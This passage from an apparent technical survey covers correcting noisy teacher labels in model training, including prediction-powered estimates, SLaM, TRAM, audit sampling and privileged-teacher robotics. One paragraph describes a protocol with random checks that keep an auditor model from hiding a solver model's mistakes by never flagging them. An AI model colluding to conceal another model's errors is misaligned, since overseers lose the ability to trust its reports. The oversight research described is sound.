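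A better teacher makes the estimate more precise. The teacher's error is $+1$ for a false alarm, $-1$ for a missed fault and 0 otherwise, so its variance is $0.10+0.02-0.08^2=0.1136$. The variance of the teacher's labels is $0.62\times0.38=0.2356$. Treating the two averages as independent, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1136}{500}+\frac{0.2356}{10{,}000}}\approx 0.016,$$

or 1.6 percentage points. The 500 verified labels alone would give 52% with a standard error of 2.2 points, and the company would need about 1,000 of them to get down to 1.6.

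With only 20 verified changes, the corrected estimate would have a standard error of about 7.5 points, almost as large as the 8-point error the correction is meant to remove. The company would therefore gain little over using the teacher's uncorrected figure.

The company can also rely less on the teacher by starting from the verified average of 52% and adding only a fraction $\lambda$ of the difference between the teacher's 62% on all changes and its 60% on the verified ones. $\lambda=1$ gives the 54% above, and $\lambda=0$ ignores the teacher. Here the most precise choice is about 0.78, which gives 53.6% with a standard error of 1.5 points. More unverified changes would barely reduce this error. Frankel and colleagues prove that no unbiased method of this kind can have a standard error below a limit that depends on the number of verified labels, and in this example the limit is 1.4 points.

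They also cite two results that limit how much such corrections can help. Mani and colleagues showed that choosing $\lambda$ from the data can do worse than using the verified labels alone, unless the teacher's labels are sufficiently correlated with the true ones. The correlation required depends on the number of verified labels. Dorner and colleagues showed that when a model grades another model and is no more accurate than the one it grades, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of verified labels needed by more than half.

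### Using the correction in training

To train a student, the company needs a corrected loss, and the same subtraction provides one:

$$L = L_{\text{ver}}(y) + \lambda\,\big[L_{\text{unv}}(f) - L_{\text{ver}}(f)\big].$$

$L_{\text{ver}}(y)$ is the student's average loss on the verified changes with their verified labels, $L_{\text{ver}}(f)$ is its loss on the same changes with the teacher's labels, and $L_{\text{unv}}(f)$ is its loss on the unverified changes with the teacher's labels. If both groups of changes come from the same population, the bracket is zero on average for any fixed student, so the weight $\lambda$ changes the noise in the training signal but does not bias it. In the distillation loss of Lopez-Paz and colleagues, by contrast, giving the teacher more weight puts more of its errors into the target.

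PP-SSL, a method by Shoham and colleagues, computes the gradient of each of the three terms on small batches and adjusts $\lambda$ during training. Frankel and colleagues build on this method.

The minus sign can cause overfitting when few labels are verified. On a verified change that the teacher got wrong, the loss rewards the student for giving the teacher's answer a low probability, and with cross-entropy this reward has no limit. A student large enough to memorise the 500 changes could keep lowering its loss on them without learning anything useful about the rest.

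### ABC-Align

Frankel and colleagues accept some bias in order to get below the floor. They combine the three gradients with two weights:

$$\hat g = g_{\text{ver}}^{f} + a\,\big(g_{\text{ver}}-g_{\text{ver}}^{f}\big) + b\,\big(g_{\text{unv}}^{f}-g_{\text{ver}}^{f}\big).$$

Here $g_{\text{ver}}$ uses the verified labels, and the superscript $f$ marks gradients that use the teacher's labels. Setting $a=1$ gives PP-SSL, with $b$ in the role of $\lambda$. Setting $a=0$ and $b=1$ trains on the teacher's labels alone. If the teacher's labels bias the gradient by $B$, the combined gradient has a bias of $(1-a)B$. With plenty of unverified data, the squared error is smallest at

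$$a^* = \frac{B^2}{B^2+S/n},$$

where $S/n$ is the squared floor from the previous method. In the fault-rate example, the floor is 1.4 points and the teacher's bias is 8, so $a^*$ is 0.97 and the company should correct almost fully. If the bias were only 1 point and the floor were the same, $a^*$ would be 0.33, and the company should mostly trust the teacher.

But the company can only estimate the bias from the same 500 labels, with a standard error of about 1.5 points, so it could not tell a bias of 1 point from none. ABC-Align therefore has to estimate good values of $a$ and $b$ during training. The proof that this works assumes fresh verified examples at every step, but the paper's synthetic test reused the same 50 verified pairs across 2,000 training steps.

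The main experiments used preference data, in which each example is a pair of responses to a prompt, labelled with the one people preferred. Frankel and colleagues trained a reward model, which scores responses, by fitting only the final scoring layer of a small Llama model. They kept the human labels for 1%, 5% or 10% of the pairs and simulated a teacher's labels for the rest by randomly flipping 5%, 10% or 20% of the human labels. With 1% human labels and 20% flips, ABC-Align predicted 77% of held-out preferences correctly, compared with 70% for PP-SSL and 64% for training on the human labels alone. In a separate comparison with 5% human labels and 10% flips, ABC-Align reached only about 68%, which is hard to reconcile with 77% in a harder setting.

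Random flips are also an easy kind of error, because they favour neither longer responses nor any other style. Frankel and colleagues therefore also tried real models as teachers, with 5% human labels:

| Teacher | Agreement with people | Human labels only | All labels pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
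| GPT-2-large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Random scoring layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

The teacher in the last row agrees with people half the time on a two-way choice, which is no better than chance, so it can teach almost nothing about their preferences. PP-SSL gained nothing from it, as expected, but ABC-Align still gained 5 points, which is odd. Most of that gain probably came from a side effect of the training method, much as Provodin and colleagues could match the gains from privileged information by using a constant in its place. Some of the gain in the other rows may have the same source.

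ABC-Align also did best in two tests that trained the language model itself. The first used direct preference optimization, which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. With 5% human labels and 10% of the remaining labels flipped, ABC-Align got 72% of held-out preferences right, compared with 69% for PP-SSL and 64% for training on the human labels alone. The second test used reinforcement learning on school mathematics, with verified rewards for some prompts and a noisy reward model's scores for the rest. With 5% of prompts verified, the ABC-Align student solved 72.1% of held-out problems. PP-SSL was 1.5 to 2 points behind across the settings tested.

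### Giving doubtful labels less weight

Prediction-powered correction does not need to know which labels are likely to be wrong. If the company can predict that, it can correct each example separately. Iliopoulos and colleagues assume that the teacher mislabels an example $x$ with probability $p(x)$, and they multiply the student's loss on that example by

$$w(x)=\frac{1}{1+p(x)\,\big(D(x)-1\big)},\qquad D(x)=\frac{\text{loss on the wrong label}}{\text{loss on the true label}}.$$

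Suppose the teacher has a 20% chance of being wrong about a change, and the student gives the true label a probability of 0.9. The student's loss is 0.105 if the teacher is right and 2.303 if it is wrong, so its expected loss is 0.545. $D$ is about 22 and the weight about 0.19, which brings the expected loss back to 0.105, the student's loss on the true label.

For an unverified change, the company knows neither $p$ nor $D$. Iliopoulos and colleagues estimate both from verified changes on which the teacher and the student were about as confident as they are on the unverified one. With 500 verified changes, their rule averages over the 11 nearest. They also cap weights at 1, because a larger weight would often make the student fit a mistake it shares with the teacher.

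The gains were small. Accuracy rose from 68.3% to 69.0% on small colour photographs in ten classes, with 7,500 labelled examples. It rose from 38.4% to 38.6% on ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, with 5% of them labelled. Iliopoulos and colleagues name inaccurate weights as the main limitation. A fixed weight may also limit the gains because it only changes how much an example counts. If the teacher flags 80% of the changes that look like $x$, the student still gets the lowest loss on them by predicting 0.8, whatever the weight. They also tried recomputing the weights after every pass through the data, which typically gave larger gains.

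### Mixing the teacher's errors into the student's prediction

Kontonis, Iliopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *SLaM*, change what the student has to match. SLaM is short for student-label mixing. They assume that the teacher is right about $x$ with probability $\alpha(x)$. If the student gives a fault a probability of $q$, then it should expect the teacher to flag the change with probability

$$m = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)(1-q).$$

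The training loss compares $m$ with the teacher's label, but the deployed student outputs $q$. If a group of changes are all faulty and the teacher flags 80% of them, ordinary distillation teaches the student to output 0.8. With $\alpha=0.8$, the mixed prediction $m$ equals 0.8 when $q=1$, so the student can learn the right answer without copying the teacher's mistakes. Kontonis and colleagues prove that the true labels minimise this loss if the noise model is right and the student can represent them.

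With many classes, they assume that when the teacher is wrong, the true answer is still among its top $k$ choices. The mixing then spreads the teacher's errors over only those $k$ classes.

To estimate $\alpha$, Kontonis and colleagues use a verified set to fit a curve that predicts the teacher's accuracy from its margin, the difference between its two highest probabilities. They force the curve never to fall as the margin grows. The verified set had 500 images for the small datasets and 10,000 for ImageNet. The next table gives students' test accuracy, in per cent, with the smallest and largest labelled sets they used to train the teacher.

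| Images and labelled examples | Ordinary distillation | Weighted distillation | SLaM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 10 classes: 5,000 | 63.5 | 63.9 | 66.8 |
| Photographs, 10 classes: 17,500 | 78.6 | 78.9 | 79.2 |
| Photographs, 100 classes: 5,000 | 37.9 | 38.6 | 42.7 |
| Photographs, 100 classes: 17,500 | 63.5 | 63.6 | 64.0 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes: 5% | 41.7 | 41.7 | 48.1 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes: 30% | 69.1 | 69.2 | 69.1 |

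SLaM helped most when the teacher was poor, and its advantage nearly disappeared as the teacher improved. If the teacher makes no mistakes, $\alpha=1$ and SLaM is the same as ordinary distillation. Some other methods performed about as well. In classifying photographs of faces as male or female, with 2% of the images labelled, a loss function designed to tolerate random label noise reached 90.8% accuracy and SLaM reached 90.4%. For each run, Kontonis and colleagues reported the best test accuracy at any point in training, which somewhat inflates the results for every method. All the teachers received the same images as their students, so these experiments only test teachers whose advantage is more capacity or better labels.

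A curve from margin to accuracy also cannot distinguish false alarms from missed faults. Suppose the student could not tell the company's 500 verified changes apart, and the teacher was equally confident about all of them. The teacher flags 60% of the changes and is right on 88%, so $\alpha=0.88$. To match the teacher's flag rate, the student would predict $q=0.63$, which is further from the true rate of 52% than the teacher's 60%. The correction goes the wrong way because most of the teacher's errors are false alarms and the formula treats both kinds of error alike.

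### Confusion matrices

An older approach counts the two kinds of error separately. In the verified set, the teacher missed 10 of the 260 faulty changes (3.8%) and flagged 50 of the 240 clean ones (20.8%). These rates form a confusion matrix, which gives the probability of each recorded label for each true label. If the student assigns a probability of $q$ to a fault, the probability of a flag is $0.962q+0.208(1-q)$, and the loss compares this probability with the teacher's label. In the example above, the probability of a flag is 0.60 when $q$ is 0.52, the correct probability of a fault.

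In 2018, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed estimating such a matrix from a small trusted set and using it to correct the loss on the remaining labels. In 2017, Li and colleagues had instead trained a teacher on the trusted set, then trained the student on a mixture of each recorded label and the teacher's prediction, as in the loss of Lopez-Paz and colleagues. The mixture can help when the teacher's mistakes differ from those in the recorded labels, but it doesn't measure how often the teacher is wrong.

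The matrix gives every clean change the same chance of triggering a false alarm. Kontonis and colleagues point out that this is a poor assumption for a teacher model, whose errors depend on the example. Suppose all 50 false alarms fell on 80 harmless refactorings. The teacher would then flag 62.5% of them, but the matrix's false-alarm rate for clean changes is only 20.8%, so the student would learn that a refactoring has a 55% chance of being faulty. SLaM would do better here if the teacher were less confident about refactorings, but not if it were confidently wrong.

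Among later methods, SLaM uses a more detailed noise model, and prediction-powered training uses none. Simple noise models are still used where they are plausible. Frankel and colleagues cite a version of direct preference optimization that corrects for a known rate of random label flips, and corrections for faulty verifiers in reinforcement learning use the same two error rates as the matrix.

### Choosing which labels to verify

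A company rarely chooses at random which changes to verify. Its experts may prefer changes that are quick to judge. If the teacher's estimated fault rate is only 2 percentage points too high on those changes, the correction would give 60% instead of 54%.

They may instead check only the changes that the teacher flags. They would find that one flag in six is wrong and lower the estimate from 62% to 51.7%, but they would never find the faults that the teacher missed. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), on studies that rely on AI-labelled records, describes this practice as common and finds that it misses the errors among unflagged records, which matter most in such studies.

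The experts can still concentrate on suspicious cases if every case has a known chance of being checked. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a protocol for training language models. A solver model submits an answer, and an auditor model decides whether to flag it. A judge, such as a person or a debate procedure, reviews every flagged answer and a random fraction $\rho$ of the others. The random draw happens after the answer and the flag are fixed, and neither model can see it. The auditor therefore cannot hide the solver's mistakes by never flagging answers.

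Suppose the auditor flags 100 of 1,000 answers and the judge finds 60 of them wrong. With $\rho=0.1$, the judge also reviews 90 of the 900 unflagged answers and finds 3 wrong. Of the 190 answers reviewed, 33% are wrong, which is far too high for the whole set because the judge reviewed every flagged answer. Each unflagged answer had a one-in-ten chance of review, so each of the 3 mistakes found among them counts as ten. The weighted estimate is $60+3\times10=90$ wrong answers, or 9% of the set.

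Inverse weighting is right on average but can be very noisy. Suppose that 30 of the 900 unflagged answers are wrong and $\rho$ is only 0.01. About three times in four, the judge would see none of the 30, and the estimate would be 6%. Otherwise each mistake found would count as 100, and the estimate would be at least 16%. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026) reduces this noise by dividing by the sum of the weights drawn instead of the number of items, but this introduces a small bias.

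Agarwal and colleagues also say that answers the judge has not reviewed should not enter the training data as verified correct. A company that recorded every unflagged change as "verified clean" would make this mistake.

The weights can be combined with the teacher's predictions. If $R_i=1$ when someone checks change $i$, and $\pi_i$ is the chance of that check, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f(x_i)+\frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\big(y_i-f(x_i)\big)\right].$$

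If every change has the same $500/10{,}000$ chance of being checked, this is the prediction-powered estimate again. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that an estimator of this type is unbiased even when the predictions are inaccurate, provided the evaluators fix the chances in advance, draw the checks independently, and never use a prediction from a model fitted on the same item's label.

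The company can therefore set the chances in many ways. It could group changes by the teacher's confidence and sample at random within each group, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) does. The confidence scores need not be accurate, because they only define the groups. Another model could also choose the chance for each change as it arrives. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) proves that its guarantee holds even if this model is biased or adversarial, as long as no chance falls below a fixed minimum and the decision to check comes before anyone sees the label. A bad model does lead to wasted checks. This paper's method compares an old model with its replacement and checks only cases where they disagree, since the others cannot affect the comparison.

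If the company checks in two rounds, it has to combine the chances of being checked in each. A change with a 10% chance in the first round and 20% in the second had an overall chance of $1-0.9\times0.8=28\%$. The first round can also show whether there is enough data to draw a conclusion. In a simulation in *Who Is the Regression About?*, a first round of 400 records found only four missed cases and was inconclusive, while a round of 1,500 was enough to show where to look next.

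These corrections don't help with old checks if nobody recorded how likely each change was to be checked. If experts chose the 500 changes by instinct, the company can only guess at the weights. If the experts never looked at some kind of change, no weighting of the changes they did check can represent it.

### Errors that the verified set cannot reveal

The verified changes may also come from a different period or part of the code than the unverified ones. Suppose the 500 are from last year and only 30% of this year's changes are faulty. If the teacher misses faults and raises false alarms at the same rates as before, it now flags 43.4% of changes. Subtracting last year's 8 points gives 35.4%, which is still too high. The confusion matrix gives the correct 30% because it relies only on the two error rates, not on the share of faulty changes. But if developers have started using a new programming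 language, the error rates have probably changed too, and both corrections fail. Weighted distillation and SLaM have the same weakness because they assume that a given level of confidence means the same as it did on the verified set.

Errors that the verifier shares with the teacher are harder to notice. Suppose 4% of all changes contain a timing fault that both the experts and the teacher overlook. The experts record 52% of the verified changes as faulty, when 56% are. The corrected estimate for the whole set is still 54%, with the same standard error of 1.6 points, although the true rate is now about 58%. Checking more changes this way would only make the company more confident in the wrong number. Random audits don't help either. Agarwal and colleagues note that their weighted estimate is unbiased for the judge's verdicts, which may differ from the truth.

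A privileged teacher makes such shared errors more likely if it has the same bug reports that the experts use, because both will miss any fault that no user has reported. The company would have to verify some changes with evidence the teacher did not have, such as newly written tests.

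## Experiments with classifiers trained on noisy labels

A company with 9,500 unchecked labels cannot tell how many mistakes its student model has copied from them. Researchers can measure this by taking data whose true labels they know, training a model on a version with some wrong labels, and testing it against the true labels. The main experiments of this kind date from 2015 to 2024, and most use image classifiers that are small by today's standards.

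### Four synthetic tests

Lopez-Paz and colleagues designed four tasks to find out which kinds of privileged information a student can use. In each task, an example is a list of 50 random numbers with a label of 0 or 1. The student gives each number a weight and predicts 1 if the weighted sum is positive. It trains on 200 examples, using either the recorded labels or only the teacher's soft targets. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over 100 repetitions.

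| What the teacher sees | Teacher | Student alone | Student with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact distance from the true boundary ("clean labels") | 96 | 88 | 95 |
| The inputs before noise was added ("clean features") | 90 | 68 | 70 |
| Only the three inputs that matter ("relevant features") | 98 | 89 | 97 |
| Three inputs that matter, different for each example | 96 | 55 | 56 |

In the clean-labels task, noise flips about 5% of the labels, but the teacher's input includes each example's true distance from the boundary between the classes. This distance is a weighted sum of the student's own inputs, so the student can learn the weights from it. In principle, about 50 exact distances would be enough to calculate all 50 weights, whereas a label only shows which side of the boundary an example is on.

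Relevant features help for a similar reason. The label depends on only three of the 50 numbers, and a student trained without a teacher has to find those three from 200 examples. The teacher gets only those three, so it learns quickly. Its soft targets change only when those three numbers change, which teaches the student to ignore the other 47.

Clean features don't help because the teacher's answers depend on information the student cannot recover. The student receives each number with random noise added, and the noise is as large as the signal. Even a student with the true weights would be right only 75% of the time, so it could not match the teacher's 90%. The improvement from 68% to 70% was not statistically significant.

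In the last task, the three relevant numbers are chosen at random for each example, and nothing in the example indicates which three. A student with ideal weights would be right only about 58% of the time. Lopez-Paz and colleagues compare this task to giving the teacher a box around the object in a photograph. But a classifier can often find the object from the pixels, so the result probably understates how much such boxes could help a student.

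They also ran experiments on real images. On handwritten digits, the teacher saw the full 28 by 28 pixels and the student saw a 7 by 7 version. With 300 or 500 training examples, the teacher improved the student's accuracy significantly, though less as the number of examples grew. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the teacher saw clean photographs and the student saw noisy ones. Distillation on 300 labelled photographs did not help, which matches the synthetic result for clean features. The student improved when the teacher also provided soft targets for the rest of the 50,000 training photographs, because it then had many more labelled examples.

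### TRAM

*Transfer and Marginalize* (Collier, Jenatton and colleagues, 2022) introduces TRAM, a method for using information about who provided each label, such as the annotator's ID, speed and experience. It trains one network with two outputs, or "heads", instead of a separate teacher and student.

A shared part of the network first turns the image $x$ into a representation $\phi(x)$, a list of numbers that summarises it. One head, $\pi$, receives this representation and the annotator information $a$. The other head, $\psi$, receives only the representation. Both heads try to predict the recorded label $\tilde y$, and the training loss is the sum of their losses:

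$$\ell\big(\pi(\phi(x),a),\tilde y\big)+\ell\big(\psi(\phi(x)),\tilde y\big).$$

Gradients from the $\pi$ head update that head and the shared representation, while gradients from the $\psi$ head update only the $\psi$ head. After training, the developers discard $\pi$ and deploy the representation with $\psi$, so the finished model needs no annotator information and takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one.

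Suppose a careless annotator labels a photograph of a cat as "truck". An ordinary network that trains for long enough will memorise this label by distorting its representation until this cat looks like a truck. In TRAM, the head that receives $a$ can learn that this annotator is unreliable, or memorise the mistake from the annotator's details, without distorting the representation. The other head still trains on "truck", but it is typically a single layer with little capacity to memorise individual mistakes.

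The deployed head still learns from the noisy labels, so its ideal prediction is the noisy distribution, for the reason given in the theory section. TRAM can help only by improving the representation from which the head learns.

Collier and colleagues tested TRAM on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with labels from crowd workers. They deliberately kept many labels from the worst annotators, so that about 79% were correct. An ordinary network reached 67.0% accuracy on clean test labels, and TRAM reached 70.1%. They also relabelled ImageNet using 16 existing image classifiers and one source of random labels, which left 68% of the labels correct. On this dataset, TRAM raised accuracy from 71.7% to 72.5%.

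Ordinary distillation did just as well without annotator information, at 70.1% on CIFAR-10H and 72.6% on ImageNet. Giving the teacher that information added only 0.1 points on each dataset. The best results, 71.8% and 73.8%, came from combining TRAM with soft targets from a privileged teacher.

### Which information helps

Ortiz-Jimenez, Collier and colleagues (2023), in *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?*, compared these methods on noisier data. For CIFAR-10H and the similar CIFAR-10N, they chose a wrong label for each photograph whenever any annotator had given one. They also used CIFAR-100N, which has 100 classes, and ImageNet-PI, which has labels from 16 image classifiers, with extra randomness to create more mistakes. The privileged information in ImageNet-PI is each classifier's size, accuracy and confidence in the label.

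They also tested a more compute-intensive method, here called averaging. It trains a network that takes $a$ as an input and, at test time, averages the network's predictions over about 1,000 values of $a$ from the training data. The next table gives the percentage accuracy on clean test labels.

| | CIFAR-10H | CIFAR-10N | CIFAR-100N | ImageNet-PI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training labels that are correct | 35.4 | 59.8 | 59.8 | 16.2 |
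| Ordinary training | 55.0 | 80.6 | 60.4 | 47.7 |
| Distillation, ordinary teacher | 47.9 | 80.4 | 60.6 | 50.2 |
| Distillation, privileged teacher | 45.4 | 80.2 | 61.1 | 51.0 |
| TRAM | 64.9 | 80.5 | 59.7 | 53.3 |
| Averaging | 64.0 | 82.0 | 60.0 | 55.6 |

TRAM gained about 10 points on CIFAR-10H and nearly 6 on ImageNet-PI, but nothing on CIFAR-10N or CIFAR-100N. CIFAR-10H records the annotator's details for each label, whereas CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N only give averages over batches of photographs. Distillation from a privileged teacher never beat distillation from an ordinary teacher by more than 0.8 points.

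To find out what makes the information useful, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues replaced the real annotator records with artificial ones. The next table gives TRAM's accuracy with each kind.

| What TRAM's privileged head sees | CIFAR-10H | CIFAR-10N | CIFAR-100N | ImageNet-PI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 64.9 | 80.5 | 59.7 | 53.3 |
| Whether the label is wrong | 63.3 | 87.9 | 62.4 | 53.6 |
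| The recorded label itself | 38.3 | 48.9 | 34.9 | 41.0 |
| Whether the label is wrong and, if so, the label | 67.8 | 89.3 | 67.4 | 56.5 |

TRAM performed very badly when given the recorded label. The privileged head could copy that label without using the image, so almost no useful gradient reached the representation. The software company would risk the same failure if it gave the privileged head the bug reports it had used to write the labels.

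TRAM did best when it received the recorded label only for mislabelled examples. The privileged head could then copy the wrong labels, but it had to use the image to predict the correct ones. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues conclude that the best privileged information separates wrong labels from correct ones and makes the wrong ones easy to memorise without the image.

The company could not use this ideal information in practice, because it would have to know which labels are wrong, and it could then remove them. But the result suggests a method that works without that knowledge. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues gave each training example its own list of random numbers, alongside the real records, so that the privileged head could use the list to memorise the example's label. This raised TRAM's accuracy from 64.9% to 66.8% on CIFAR-10H and from 80.5% to 83.9% on CIFAR-10N. They tried more settings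 for this version than for plain TRAM, which may account for some of the gain.

Some methods that use no privileged information also did well. For example, sparse over-parameterization gives each training example extra parameters that can absorb a wrong label. It reached 87.9% on CIFAR-10N, well ahead of TRAM, but only 59.2% on CIFAR-10H, where the annotator records are better. Combining it with the random-number version of TRAM raised these figures to 88.5% and 70.9%, so a company with detailed records has reason to use both.

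The benefit depends on how many labels are wrong. In a version of CIFAR-10H with 95% correct labels, ordinary training reached 85.8% accuracy and TRAM 85.1%. On ImageNet-PI with 52% correct labels, TRAM gained 1.4 points.

A few verified labels also helped TRAM and averaging, but not ordinary training. In the main comparison, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues used noisy labels even to choose each method's settings and decide when to stop training. When they instead used true labels for this on CIFAR-10H, which took about 400 photographs, TRAM rose from 64.9% to 67.7% and averaging from 64.0% to 70.6%.

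### Pi-DUAL

*Pi-DUAL* (2023) uses a pair of networks to model how noisy labels arise, with the aim of fitting the correct labels and detecting the wrong ones during training. TRAM, by contrast, trains its deployed head on every recorded label as though it were correct.

*Pi-DUAL* reports the best accuracy at the time on datasets with high-quality privileged information, and reports that the method can handle millions of examples and thousands of classes. The restriction to high-quality information fits the difference between CIFAR-10H and CIFAR-10N. The method also works if scrambled codes replace the annotators' IDs, because it only needs to know which labels came from the same person.

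Detecting mistakes could help the software company beyond training, because its experts could check the suspicious labels first. However, annotator records cannot reveal a mistake that every annotator makes.

### The case against privileged information

Provodin and colleagues reran several of the original experiments to find out where the reported gains came from. They first increased the amount of data in the synthetic tests. In the clean-labels task with 200 examples, their student reached 95% with a teacher and 87% without one. With 1,000 examples the scores were 95% and 94%, and with 2,000 they were equal. In the relevant-features task, a 12-point gap at 200 examples disappeared by 5,000. They accept that the teacher helps when data is scarce but doubt that anyone would have such good privileged information in practice.

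They then trained the models for longer than Lopez-Paz and colleagues, who had stopped the handwritten-digit experiment after 50 epochs, or passes through the training data. The teacher's advantage was visible at that point but soon disappeared when all the models continued training. The comparison at 50 epochs also favoured distillation, because the teacher had already trained for another 50.

Another of the original experiments appears to have contained a programming error. The task was to predict the forces in a robot arm's joints, and the code divided the teacher's targets by the temperature, so higher temperatures pushed the targets towards zero. Provodin and colleagues got the best student of all when they replaced the teacher with one whose output was always zero.

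Provodin and colleagues returned to a test of TRAM by Collier and colleagues, in which a network learns a sine curve from 2,500 points and 30% of the labels are random. The privileged information shows which labels are random. Collier and colleagues trained their networks for 10 epochs and found that this information led to a better representation. After 200 epochs, Provodin and colleagues found no difference between TRAM and an ordinary network. TRAM also did just as well when they replaced the privileged information with zeros, which suggests that its faster learning came from the two-headed design. Both TRAM and the ordinary network learned a curve about 0.7 times the true height, because the random labels average to zero.

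They also studied a simple case in which teacher and student are linear regressions trained on the same labelled examples. They calculate that distillation slightly increases the student's error. For ordinary least squares, it actually makes no difference. The teacher's residuals are uncorrelated with the student's inputs in the training data, so fitting the teacher's predictions gives the student the same weights as fitting the labels. This doesn't contradict the variance argument in the theory section, which assumed a teacher that had already learned its task. A teacher that has to learn from the student's examples needs some other advantage, such as a simpler task or unlabelled examples for which it can supply targets.

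Finally, Provodin and colleagues experimented on four real datasets. The sizes they report range from about 90,000 to 900,000 examples. In the shopping data, for example, the privileged information was whether a customer clicked on a product or added it to the cart, and the label was whether they bought it. The first two rows of the table give a score where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, and the other two give accuracy in per cent.

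| Task | Ordinary training | TRAM | Distillation | Teacher with privileged information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 63.1 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 73.2 |
| Heart disease | 61.6 | 61.6 | 61.1 | 67.4 |
| Hazardous asteroids | 90.3 | 90.3 | 90.3 | 91.4 |
| Smoking and drinking | 69.1 | 66.5 | 69.1 | 73.1 |

The teacher was always better than the ordinary model, so the information was useful to a model that had access to it. The students gained none of that advantage, and on the smoking and drinking data TRAM did clearly worse than ordinary training.

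### Where the results conflict

The two sides disagree mainly about TRAM. Both found that a privileged teacher adds little to distillation when there is plenty of data. Collier and colleagues and Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues developed or promoted TRAM, so they had some interest in finding distillation weaker, but Provodin and colleagues had no such interest and found the same.

TRAM's results differ between studies partly because the privileged information describes different things. On CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-PI, many labels are wrong and the privileged information concerns where the labels came from. In the four real datasets of Provodin and colleagues, it consists of extra facts about the customer, patient or asteroid. Those datasets may also have had few wrong labels for TRAM to protect the representation from. The results show that TRAM's benefit doesn't extend to these four tasks, but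 Provodin and colleagues did not rerun CIFAR-10H or ImageNet, so they did not test its largest reported gains.

Longer training also has different effects in the two settings. It let the ordinary network catch up in the sine-curve test, but it does harm on CIFAR-10H, where the networks are large enough to memorise wrong labels. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained every network to the end instead of stopping at the best point, accuracy fell from 55.0% to 42.6% with ordinary training but only from 64.9% to 59.2% with TRAM, so TRAM's advantage grew.

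The two sides also disagree about model size. Collier and colleagues found that TRAM's gain on ImageNet shrank from 0.8 points to 0.3 when they used a network with a quarter of the parameters. They attribute this to the smaller network being unable to memorise wrong labels and so needing less protection. Provodin and colleagues suggest instead that the full-size network had not trained for long enough, which gave TRAM's design an advantage. The CIFAR-10H results favour the first explanation, but Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also found that accuracy fell when they made the shared part of the network too large, because it then memorised the wrong labels itself.

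On CIFAR-10N, TRAM's accuracy ranged from 48.9% to 89.3% depending on what the privileged head saw, although the photographs and labels were the same, so the two-headed design alone cannot explain its accuracy. Real annotator records may help by revealing who is reliable, but this result does not establish that. An annotator's ID, response time and number of earlier labels together come close to identifying a single label, so they may work partly like the random numbers, as an aid to memorising. Researchers could test this by shuffling the CIFAR-10H records among the photographs. If TRAM kept most of its 10-point gain, information about reliability would explain little of that gain.

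The circle experiment by Bokov and colleagues, described in the theory section, is a small-scale control of this kind. Only the accuracy of the privileged information changed, so the information itself probably produced the gain. However, the researchers built the link between that information and label errors into the experiment, whereas a company would usually have to learn that link from its data.

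## Robots, recommender systems and safety filters in use

The classifiers in the previous section learned from fixed datasets. A robot's actions change what it observes next, so one mistake can put it in a situation that nobody demonstrated. But a simulator already contains the position of every car and the friction of the ground, so developers who train a robot in one can give this information to a teacher with almost no extra effort.

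### Robots trained in simulation

In *Learning by Cheating*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated car to drive through towns using one forward-facing camera. In *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a four-legged robot of about 12 kg to walk on unfamiliar ground. Both teams trained in two stages.

In the first stage, a teacher learns to act using privileged information. The driving teacher receives an overhead map of the lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians around the car. It learns where to steer by imitating about four hours of driving by a hand-written autopilot. The walking teacher learns by trial and error. It receives the robot's current state and 17 numbers describing conditions such as friction and payload. An encoder network compresses the 17 numbers into 8.

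In the second stage, a student learns to act without this information. The driving student gets the camera image, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left", and learns to predict the same path as the teacher. The walking student keeps the teacher's control network but estimates the 8 numbers from the robot's last half second of movement. This is possible because a joint rarely moves exactly as commanded, and the difference depends on the load and the ground.

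In the second stage, both teams let the student act and used the privileged information to work out the right answer in each situation the student reached. Kumar and colleagues explain that recordings of a good walker would contain only good walking, so a student trained on them would not learn to cope with its own mistakes.

Chen and colleagues measured how much each part of their method contributed. The table gives the percentage of routes completed in a simulated town and in weather that the student had not trained in.

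| How the student learned | Routes completed |
|---|---|
| Imitating the autopilot directly | 20 |
| Imitating the teacher on recorded drives | 16 |
| The same, plus the teacher's answers while the student drives | 64 |
| Recorded drives, with the teacher's answers for all four commands | 96 |
| Both additions | 100 |

The gains came from querying the privileged teacher about situations and commands that were not in the recordings, such as a sudden command to turn right in the middle of a left turn. Having the teacher did not help by itself. The 20% is also a weak baseline, partly because the recordings contained none of the deliberate steering errors that earlier imitation methods relied on. One of those methods completed 92% of the same routes.

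All of these scores come from a simulator, and this benchmark counts a route as completed even if the car hits something or runs a red light. On a stricter benchmark, where a serious collision counts as failure, the student completed 85% of routes in dense traffic and new weather, compared with 67% for the best earlier method. After an update changed the simulator's graphics and pedestrians, a retrained student and the teacher both completed every route on empty streets in familiar weather. In new weather, the teacher still completed all of them, but the student completed only 70%. The teacher's map looks the same in any weather, so the student probably failed because it couldn't interpret the camera images well enough, not because it hadn't learned to drive. In dense traffic and new weather, the teacher completed only 45% of routes, so even a perfect copy of it would have failed on most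 of them.

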